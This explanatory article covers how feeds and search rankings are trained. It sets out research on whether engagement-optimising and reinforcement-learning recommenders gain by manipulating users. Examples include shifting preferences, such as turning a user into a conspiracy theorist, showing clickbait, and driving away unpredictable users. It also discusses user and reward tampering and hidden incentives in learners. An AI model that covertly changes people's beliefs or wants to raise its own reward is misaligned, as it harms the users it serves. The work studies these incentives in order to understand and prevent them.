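# Recommender Systems, Search Rankings and the Incentive to Manipulate Users

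## How feeds and search rankings are trained, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos, articles or other items that each user of a service sees. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted them in the 2010s. Search engines do the related job of ordering web pages in response to a typed query.

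Most platforms tune their recommenders to raise engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes and watch time. A feed can do this by matching what a person already wants, or by changing the person so that they become easier to engage. Researchers have disputed since the late 2010s whether optimising engagement over the long run rewards changing people, and whether any system in use works that way.

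### How a feed comes together

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many large recommenders share. The platform removes items that break its rules from the pool. When someone opens the app, a fast, crude search narrows the pool, which may hold billions of items, to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Many systems then compare the top items and reorder them, for instance to stop a single creator from filling the screen. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, this reordering typically also serves long-term engagement.

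In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the published code of X, formerly Twitter. They found that the For You timeline gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Models predict how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are old, already seen or unsafe, and a final stage mixes the rest with advertisements.

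Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give X's formula for scoring posts as a weighted sum, S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the weight the company puts on it. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, against 4% and 0.6% for post B. Post A scores 0.077 and post B scores 0.101, so B ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut a reply to 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, A now scores 0.060 and B 0.050, so A ranks higher even though the user and the posts are the same. Li and Gao point out that the weights are the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth.

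Whatever the user does next becomes training data. The system predicts how a user will respond to a post from records of how similar users engaged with similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that one person who uses TikTok for an hour a day for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. According to the essay, engagement became the target because it gives quick feedback. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people come back next year, but an algorithm can't use those outcomes to choose which post to show now, while a click or a skip arrives within seconds. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to someone. The correlation is imperfect, so many systems add other signals.

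### One step or many

Suppose a user opens a video app most evenings and watches cooking clips. The app can show her another cooking clip, which she watches for three minutes on average, or the first episode of a long true-crime series, which she watches for one. If the app shows her the first episode, she starts following the series and watches each later episode for six minutes.

A one-step predictor shows the cooking clip every evening because its predicted viewing time is three minutes, compared with one minute for the other video. The calculation doesn't include either video's effect on the next day's viewing.

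A bandit method also experiments by sometimes showing an item with uncertain prospects to learn how the user responds. It balances what it may learn against the minutes it gives up. A standard bandit still assumes that each choice has no effect on what happens later. It therefore credits the opening episode with one minute and treats the six-minute evenings that follow as if they would have happened anyway.

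Reinforcement learning (RL) removes that restriction by training a system, through trial and feedback, to choose actions that maximise total reward over time. The *state* is the situation in which the system acts, though the app can observe only the record of what she has watched. The *action* is the video it shows next, and the *reward* is the number the system receives afterwards, here the minutes watched. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on what the system has observed. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training, and a system that counts only the present step is *myopic*.

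Engineers often set the horizon through a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0, the cooking clip is worth three minutes and the series one. Over an endless run of evenings, cooking clips are worth 3/(1 − γ) and the series is worth 1 + 6γ/(1 − γ), so the series is worth more when γ exceeds 0.4. Both calculations describe the same user over different horizons. The horizon can be short in practice. In *RecoMind* (2025), an RL framework for large recommenders, each episode ends when the user leaves, so the reward doesn't depend on what the user is like a month later.

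Those six minutes an evening could have several explanations. She may have always liked crime stories and only needed to be introduced to them. Her taste may have changed. Or she may keep watching because of cliffhangers and a reluctance to waste the hours she has already put in, even though she would rather stop. The minutes watched are the same in each case, so an algorithm that receives only minutes has no basis for recommending a series she likes over one she would rather stop watching.

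### How search differs

A search engine has less freedom than a feed because the query limits what it can sensibly return. Stray and colleagues add that search results vary much less from person to person than feeds do. The training signals also differ. Human judges can rate whether a page is relevant to a query, and clicks are a cheaper substitute. Google uses both, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found in its remedies ruling in the federal antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Google's RankEmbed models learn from search logs and human raters' scores. Another component, Navboost, aggregates 13 months of queries and clicks, a volume that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

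People click on high-ranked results partly because they are ranked high, so clicks can be a misleading measure of which results are better. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006) discusses one correction, which is to treat a click only as evidence that the result was better than those the user skipped above it. But every such comparison favours a lower result over a higher one, so reversing the whole list satisfies all of them. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) describes a method that instead gives more weight to clicks on positions users look at less often. If users look at the fifth result a third as often as the first, a click on the fifth counts three times as much.

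Position bias is a nuisance for engineers, and it also makes a biased ranking potentially powerful, since whoever orders the list partly decides what people read. But rater scores give search a check that a feed trained on engagement alone lacks, because a shift in a searcher's opinions doesn't change how a rater scores a page.

### Russell's argument

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to present items the user likes to click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage.

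Narrowing a user's interests could earn a recommender more clicks. Suppose a user is equally likely to want football, cooking, chess, news or music on any given evening, and clicks only if the top item matches. The recommender's best guess earns a click one evening in five. If the user's interests narrow to football, the guess succeeds every evening, though the user enjoys football no more than before. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

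*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) notes that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because the platform has more content that suits them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. This explains the incentive to manipulate users more precisely than predictability does, since a user who reliably ignores everything is predictable but earns the platform nothing.

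The forum post grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so the gain might be negligible compared with random noise and the benefit of showing people what they already like. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with under 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, because people "are just not that predictable". This leaves plenty of room to improve how posts are matched to existing tastes, as the objection supposes. But the essay also holds that recommenders are accurate in the aggregate, and a shift too weak to notice in one person might still be detectable across hundreds of millions. The objection therefore concerns the size of the incentive and gives no reason to think it is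 absent.

### Influence, preference shift and manipulation

Influence is any change a system causes in what its users do, feel, believe or want. Every feed influences its users, if only by giving them information. A preference shift is a narrower kind of influence, a change in what a user wants or values that results from what the system showed them. Neither is bad in itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of an RL system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless without that incentive.

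Manipulation is narrower, and philosophers disagree about where it begins. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing accounts by four criteria, all of which are awkward to apply: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. The true-crime series meets this test at any γ above 0.4. But a system may never act on an incentive if it has too little data or training, and a system with random settings could, very occasionally, behave manipulatively without one.

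*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they do not. It is hard to say which ignorance matters, because most people know that an algorithm picks their videos but few could say what it optimises. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of conversational AI, focuses on ignorance of the goal, defining manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. The cliffhanger suggests how, since a viewer can see what the series is doing to her and still not stop.

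On one definition, an action *harms* someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this to a feed means imagining the user without the recommender, and nobody has settled whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. People also change on their own. If a user would have grown more partisan without the feed, deciding whether a feed that keeps them moderate has harmed them means taking a political side.

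For that reason, a workable definition does not require harm. It also does not always require covertness, so that it can include the cliffhanger. It defines manipulation as influence that serves the influencer's ends and either is covert or bypasses a person's judgement. The condition that the influence serves the influencer's ends partly replaces a requirement of intent, and one can check it against a training objective by asking whether the change in the user raises the score.

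### Why intent is hard to ascribe to an algorithm

Many accounts of manipulation between people require that the manipulator intend it. Carroll and colleagues adapt this requirement to software without attributing a mind to it. Under their definition, a system has intent if, when it performs a behaviour, one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This separates a system that stumbles on a manipulative act during random exploration from one that repeats the act systematically because it works.

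Intent is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues review a legal scheme from their co-author Henry Ashton that has four conditions: alternatives exist, the system can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that the action causes the result, and the result benefits it. The video app clearly meets three of these. Other videos were available, the watch record shows whether the user follows the series, and her viewing raises the reward. Foresight is harder to establish. Model-free RL training produces a rule or a set of ratings for actions, with no explicit forecast of how the user will change. A high rating for the opening episode summarizes past cases in which long viewing followed. There is no agreement on whether that counts as foresight or only as a habit that was rewarded.

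A behavioural test would avoid the question. Under a proposal by Kenton and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, a system counts as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One could retrain the app on users in whom the series leaves no lasting habit and see whether the policy stops promoting it. This requires control of the system's training, which outside researchers rarely have. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible whatever one concludes about the algorithm's intent.

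### Four claims that need evidence

The charge that engagement optimisation manipulates people breaks into four claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others:

1. The objective rewards changing users, so that the policies which score best are ones that change them.
2. Learning algorithms, with realistic data and training, find such policies.
3. Ranking can move people: what a system shows, and in what order, alters what they feel, believe or want.
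4. Deployed systems do move people, and do so because it raises the objective.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses terms that separate the objective from the algorithm. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour at better than chance levels given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually adopts it. Reasoning about an objective can establish only that an incentive is present. A myopic algorithm may leave it hidden, and a learner may fail to pursue it because the pattern is too hard to learn or because easier gains dominate. The forum writer who doubts Russell is questioning whether the incentive is pursued.

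The best-known experiments on people test only whether ranking can influence them. In the 2014 Facebook study, researchers altered the emotional content of users' feeds. In their search experiments, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ordered results to favour a candidate. Because researchers chose the manipulation in both cases, even a large effect would not show whether an algorithm optimising for engagement would ever arrive at it.

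Manipulation is hardest to establish in deployed systems, because the claim is partly about why a system behaves as it does. Suppose a feed shows more and more posts that make people angry. The policy may favor these posts because they draw replies today, with any lasting irritability among readers a by-product. Or it may favor them because irritable readers reply more next month. Only the second policy changes users in order to engage them, but the feed might look identical either way. Carroll and colleagues see some evidence of learned manipulation in the fact that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, though they grant that network effects and ordinary supply and demand probably explain part of the pattern. In the 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

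Outsiders seldom have enough access to these systems to measure manipulation. X was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in such detail, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The components that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

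## Theory: when long-run optimisation rewards changing the user

Outsiders can calculate which policies score highest under an objective without seeing a company's systems, as long as they have a description of what the system can show, how users respond and what counts as reward. This calculation addresses only the first of the four claims, that the best-scoring policies change users. The result depends heavily on how many future steps the objective counts, and a longer horizon can either create or remove an incentive to change users.

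### The path through the user's opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) models news recommendation with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. The simplest diagram in the paper has three variables at each step. The state S is the platform's record of recent recommendations and clicks. The action A is the item the system shows next. The reward R depends on how the record changes, since any new click is added to it.

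This diagram omits the opinions and interests that a user's record misses. Suppose two students join a platform, receive the same three articles about student politics and click on all of them. One cares about politics, while the other clicked because friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but if the platform now shows both an article about federal politics, the first student is more likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θ for these opinions and interests. An arrow runs from θ to the next record, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from the action to the next θ, because what people read can change what they think. The new diagram does not specify the strength or direction of that effect.

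A recommendation can now affect reward in two ways. Along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₁, today's item earns a click today, as the designer intended. Along the path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂, today's item changes the user's opinions, which affect whether she clicks on tomorrow's item and so affect tomorrow's reward. The change in opinion may also last for many steps before it affects a click. Even the shortest path through opinions ends at tomorrow's reward, so changing opinions adds nothing to the score of a system with γ = 0, which counts only today's reward.

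In the vocabulary of causal influence diagrams, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when it lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The choice of action can then alter the expected reward by altering that variable. Here θ₂ is such a variable. But this is a fact about the arrows only, and changing the user's opinions might lower the reward. If some change within the system's power would raise it, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the system has an *instrumental goal* to bring that change about. They use the idea in two definitions:

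- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some step.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its policy π recommends something different from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later opinions.

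The definition of exploitation resembles the previous section's behavioural test of agency, which would retrain the video app on users in whom the crime series leaves no lasting habit. The definition also distinguishes between the two explanations of the feed full of angry posts. If the system shows the posts only because they get replies today, π and π′ agree and there is no tampering. If it shows them because irritable readers will reply more next month, π and π′ differ.

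The definition is less demanding in other respects. A single different recommendation in a single state is enough to meet it, however small the effect, and where training involves chance, two runs might differ that much by luck. The change also does not have to be bad for the user. A system that introduces someone to chess because a chess player will watch more videos next month also meets the definition.

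### Why this is not reward tampering

AI safety researchers had already studied systems that interfere with their own reward function. For example, a household robot might earn reward according to its estimate of what its owner wants. If the robot can alter that estimate, it may earn more reward by making the owner appear to want whatever is easiest to do. Formally, the reward is R(S; θ), where the correct value of the parameters θ does not depend on the robot's actions. The robot collects reward according to its current estimate of θ, and tampering moves that estimate away from the correct value.

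Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender resembles this case only superficially. The user's response decides whether a recommendation earns any reward, but the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, that no recommendation alters. The user is part of the environment, and her opinions are a hidden parameter of the *transition function*, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Recommendations change those opinions themselves, rather than distorting an estimate of a fixed correct value. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore describe user tampering as a kind of transition tampering.

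The distinction matters because three of the remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden parameters at one step do not affect the next state. In a recommender, the hidden parameters are the user's preferences, and they affect the next state through clicks. The system needs those clicks to learn what users like, so these remedies do not work for recommenders.

### A decision process in which the user changes

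The standard model behind RL, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, because they want to ask whose judgement should count when a person's wants change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* is a tuple

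M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same video can receive a different reward after the person's cognitive state changes.

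Someone has to choose which θ scores each step. In a recommender trained on engagement, the method of data collection makes that choice, because a click comes from the user as she is at that moment. If one treats engagement as her evaluation, a simplification that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, RL recommenders maximise the *real-time reward*

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

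where H is the horizon.

This places the changing user in the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans said she did not belong there, but the disagreement is mostly about notation. If we add θ to the state, making it the pair (s, θ), real-time reward becomes the objective of an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function, and changes in the user become part of the transition function. The family of reward functions is useful for asking whether an earlier or later version of the person would approve.

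Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system with a *do-nothing policy*, π_noop. The user's cognitive state may still change under that policy, and her natural evolution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible sequences of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …. A policy influences her if it gives those sequences different probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences her. If even one optimal policy leaves her natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

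This definition is wider than one based on causal paths. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for recommending at random. The user's opinions do not affect the system's score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. But a random feed would probably still change the user, compared with no feed, so the objective would create an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues include such side effects deliberately, because they can be as harmful as changes that serve as a means to reward. For example, showing angry posts to get replies today might leave readers permanently more irritable. If every policy that maximises replies has this effect, the objective has an influence incentive even though the policy does not exploit user tampering.

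The do-nothing policy is easier to write down than to identify in practice. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a man called Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step the system either does nothing or shows him some. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step of doing nothing turns him back. Their appendix gives the full set of rewards through a second story with the same mathematics:

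| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

The natural Bob scores the first influencing step, at −100. By the second step he has changed, and he scores it and every later one at +100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. With one step the totals are −100 and 10. With two steps they are 0 and 20, so the system still does better to leave Bob alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and influence pays. (One of the appendix tables lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but with these rewards that is true only from three steps on.)

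A discount factor γ has a similar effect. Over an endless run, doing nothing earns 10/(1 − γ) and constant influence earns −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), so influence earns more when γ exceeds 0.55. At γ = 0.5 the totals are 20 for doing nothing and 0 for influence, and at γ = 0.9 they are 100 and 800. The discounted steps have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of H. At γ = 0.55 that weight is about 2.2 steps, the same break-even point as before. If the run also ends after three steps, influence earns more only when γ is above about 0.71.

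A stronger initial dislike delays the point at which influencing Bob gives the system a higher total score, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the natural Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −10,000. Influence then gives the higher total from step 113, or when γ is above about 0.991, because the system loses those points only once and keeps receiving his later self's higher score until the run ends.

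As a conspiracy theorist, Bob enjoys himself ten times as much at each step, if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding he is better off assumes one can add up a person's satisfaction over time and compare the scores of his earlier and later selves on a single scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The dispute matters for judging whether the outcome is good, but the incentive exists either way, because a recommender adds up minutes or clicks from both versions of Bob.

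In another of their examples, a person in her original state scores 5 when left alone and 0 when influenced. Once influence has changed her, she scores 25 when left alone and 20 when influenced. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A mood in which someone watches more of everything would have this structure. The objective would reward a system for keeping her in that mood even if neither version of her would choose it.

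The same mathematics can also describe influence that many people would welcome. Bob's numbers come from an appendix story about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but becomes energised and then wants more. An influence incentive is therefore not necessarily an incentive to manipulate, and because the two cases have the same rewards and transitions, you cannot tell from those alone whether the influence is acceptable.

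### When a long enough horizon always rewards influence

Bob's case depends on the numbers chosen for it, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Their Theorem 1 shows that if a changed user can yield a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user could under any policy, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

To state it in symbols, let θ₀ be the user's initial cognitive state and θ′ the changed one, let s₀ be the starting state of the environment and s′ the state just after the change, and let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step when policy π runs forever from s and θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

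r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum runs over every policy π₀ that never causes the change. Then, for a sufficiently large H, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the user.

The proof constructs a policy that brings about the change as quickly as possible and then follows π. The steps before the change may lower the total reward, but only by a finite amount, so their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The policy's total advantage over any policy that leaves the user unchanged eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps, so it keeps growing. In Bob's case, his first reaction lowers the average over 1,000 steps from 100 to only 99.8, while doing nothing gives an average of 10.

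The theorem covers a narrow class of cases. It requires a finite model with exactly two reward functions and deterministic transitions, meaning that a given action always has the same effect. The change must also be irreversible, so even Bob falls outside the theorem, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. If he instead woke up every morning as his old self, whatever he had seen, each influencing step would score −100 and influence would not be worthwhile over any horizon. Real users change gradually, partly recover and differ from one another, so the theorem does not establish what a real platform's objective rewards. It also gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be.

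Most of the empirical uncertainty is about the premise that a changed user is worth more per step than an unchanged user could be. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a model in which something close to this holds almost automatically. The model represents a user's tastes as an arrow p of length 1 and each item as an arrow q of length 1. Her liking for an item is the inner product p·q, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. When the system shows her an item, her tastes turn towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it. Her new tastes point in the direction of p + η(p·q)q, where η sets how impressionable she is.

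If the system repeatedly shows an item to a user who likes it even slightly, the tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1, a liking of 0.1 rises to 0.70 after 24 showings and to 0.996 after 50. The system can therefore easily achieve high reward by finding any item the user mildly likes and repeating it. The total reward it loses compared with a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long the run.

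In the model, the platform also seems to have no reason to change the user if its catalogue contains an item that matches her tastes exactly, because showing that item forever earns a perfect score and leaves her tastes as they were. Without such an item, the long-run gain comes from moving her tastes towards something the platform already has. Boredom could reverse the result. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content, but their equation leaves this effect out. If repetition reduced a user's liking for an item, the system would have to look for variety.

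### When a longer horizon removes a harm

Keeping the horizon short, an obvious precaution given Theorem 1, can fail, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. A user trusts a recommender. A misleading headline earns more engagement than ordinary news when she sees it, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she engages less from then on. With a horizon of one step, the best policy is to show her clickbait. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show her news until the final step, when there is no future engagement left to lose, and then clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

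Suppose that news earns 2 points a step from a trusting user and clickbait earns 3, but that after clickbait she gives only 1 point at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, an endless run of news earns 2/(1 − γ) and clickbait earns 3 + γ/(1 − γ), so news does better when γ exceeds 0.5. Suppose the same system could also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and that doing so increases its total reward when γ exceeds 0.55. Only values between 0.5 and 0.55 then avoid both harms. If a disillusioned user still gives 1.5 points a step, news does better only when γ exceeds 0.67, and no value avoids both harms because the system already gains from converting Bob above 0.55.

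In the clickbait example, the definition of exploiting user tampering also covers a system that treats the user well. A far-sighted system shows her news because clickbait would damage her trust. If recommendations had no effect on what she thinks, the same training would produce a system that shows clickbait. Because the two policies differ, the system that shows news is technically exploiting user tampering. The definition identifies policies that depend on their effect on the user, and some of those policies treat her better as a result.

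Researchers had disagreed about horizons before this, some recommending myopic systems and others pointing to harms that myopia causes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects:

- *Capability.* Some influence takes many steps, as when a system gradually teaches a difficult idea or forms a habit. A system whose training episodes are shorter than that cannot carry it out during training. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, while those that need only a few steps remain available.
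- *Payoff.* Influencing a user usually means giving up some reward now, as with Bob's first step. A longer horizon leaves more time to recover the cost.
- *Later costs.* Some influence earns reward now and loses it afterwards. A short horizon leaves the loss out of the calculation, and a longer one brings it in, provided that the loss eventually shows up in the reward. A harm that never reduces engagement has no effect on the score at any horizon.

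All three can apply to a single kind of influence. In another appendix example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence takes two steps and loses 10 points in each, after which the changed user gives 9 points, then 8, then 7 and so on. With a one-step horizon, the system cannot change the user. With two to five steps it can, but it earns less than by doing nothing. At six steps, influence earns 10 points against 6 for doing nothing, and it stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where the totals are 19 and 15. At sixteen steps they are 15 and 16, and from then on doing nothing earns more. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. They don't expect to meet such cases in practice, but the example shows that neither shorter nor longer horizons are safer in general.

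### Users who try to steer the system

In the models so far, the user reacts to what she sees without considering what the system will learn from her clicks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who do consider this. The user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. She first commits to a pattern of engagement, and the algorithm then responds with whatever maximises expected engagement (a Stackelberg game).

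One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She listens to the singer for longer, even though calm music is worth more to her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10. If she accepts both whenever they are offered, the system plays the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time, since a third of 30 minutes is 10. The algorithm also learns from each refusal what kind of listener she is, but she misses a song that she would have enjoyed somewhat.

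Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she plans. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. A user who plans beyond it can steer the algorithm towards what she values, while one who plans less far ahead ends up behaving as the algorithm's objective favours. The critical horizon can be long, partly because other listeners who do prefer the singer influence the algorithm's predictions. It becomes much shorter if the user can signal her lack of interest with a little extra effort, such as a click that otherwise brings her no benefit.

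This work qualifies the earlier results by suggesting that foresighted users can make tempting content less profitable to show, an effect missing from the calculation for Bob. But Shirali assumes that interests stay fixed during a session, so the model concerns which of a user's existing inclinations the system serves and cannot represent a preference shift. A user whose interests may change has a further problem, because her later self may send the opposite signal. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the natural Bob could protect himself by exaggerating his dislike in proportion to the horizon. The influenced Bob could respond by exaggerating his enjoyment, the natural Bob could then exaggerate more, and the exchange would never settle.

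### From an incentive to a learned policy

All of these results concern which policies score best, but a learning algorithm may never find those policies. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, Theorem 1 gives conditions under which an incentive is *present*, but the incentive may not be *revealed* to the learner, and the learner may not *pursue* it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's "learnable tampering" is also closest to a present incentive, despite its name, because it means only that changing the user would raise the reward. Their term for a policy that exploits tampering corresponds to a pursued incentive.

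Krueger and colleagues describe a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the system could become more accurate by driving away the less predictable ones. This incentive exists whatever the training method, but a myopic algorithm may not respond to it, because its training never connects a recommendation with who comes back later. The system can begin to respond if engineers add an outer loop, a second process that trains many copies of the recommender, compares their performance over a longer period and keeps the best. The outer loop can favour copies that happened to drive less predictable users away, even though the performance measure is the same.

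Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect, and it is far more common in recommendation than an outer loop of this kind. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that predicts a long-run quantity for each candidate video, such as the total time the user will spend in the session, and shows the video with the highest prediction. YouTube worked this way in 2016. The system does no planning, but total session time also depends on what it shows next, so its predictions describe the results of following the current policy. Choosing the highest prediction improves on that policy, and retraining on the new data updates the predictions to match the improved policy. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard RL procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that RL would have found for the same quantity.

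The effective horizon of such a system is therefore the longest period that its metrics cover, even if its engineers describe it as myopic. A metric that stops at the end of the session gives no credit for a change in the user whose benefit comes next month, whereas a measure of how many users return after a month does. The proof describes an idealised system. In practice, predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons between rounds of retraining, and platforms filter and reorder the results. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

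Setting γ to zero does not reliably hide the incentive. In a small test game, Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, a common RL method, sometimes settled on actions whose rewards come only later, even with γ = 0. They also point out that a system can still change people by accident when the incentive to do so is hidden.

When a large system leaves its users unchanged, it is hard to tell whether the incentive to change them is hidden from it or it has failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed could be expected to pursue it.

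## Simulations in which algorithms learn to shift users

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner can raise its score either by doing the task as intended or by changing its own future data so that the task becomes easier. A learner passes if it avoids the second method, which lowers its score now and raises it one step later. A learner that optimises only the present step should therefore pass.

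### Two tests with a shortcut

At each step of the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The second number has a variance of 1, so a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected loss on it from 1 to about 1.25. If the first number normally has a variance of σ², that guess also lowers the expected loss at the next step by σ², so it reduces the total when σ² is above 0.25. In a feed, the equivalent would be a slightly worse recommendation that makes the user's later clicks easier to predict.

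The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more now, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next reward, so cooperation is the better policy whenever γ exceeds 0.5. Constant cooperation earns 0 a step and constant defection earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should produce defection. Cooperation counts as the failure here because it means giving up reward now to reach a state with higher rewards later. Bob's recommender does the same when it shows him a first conspiracy video that he dislikes.

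Ordinary training almost always passes both tests. In the prediction test, it adjusts each guess to reduce the expected error at the current step, so the guess for the second number always returns to zero. Moving that guess away from zero can reduce the error on the other number, but only at the next step, and the update doesn't connect that reduction to the earlier guess. In the dilemma test, the RL method REINFORCE with γ = 0 credits each move only with the reward from the same step, so it learns to defect.

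*Population-based training* often fails, although the loss and the rewards stay the same. After every T steps, this outer loop compares the learners' latest scores, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies the learning rates. A learner that happens to have been cooperating benefits from its past cooperation, so it scores well and is copied. Krueger and colleagues found more failures in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals between comparisons, which allow more copying.

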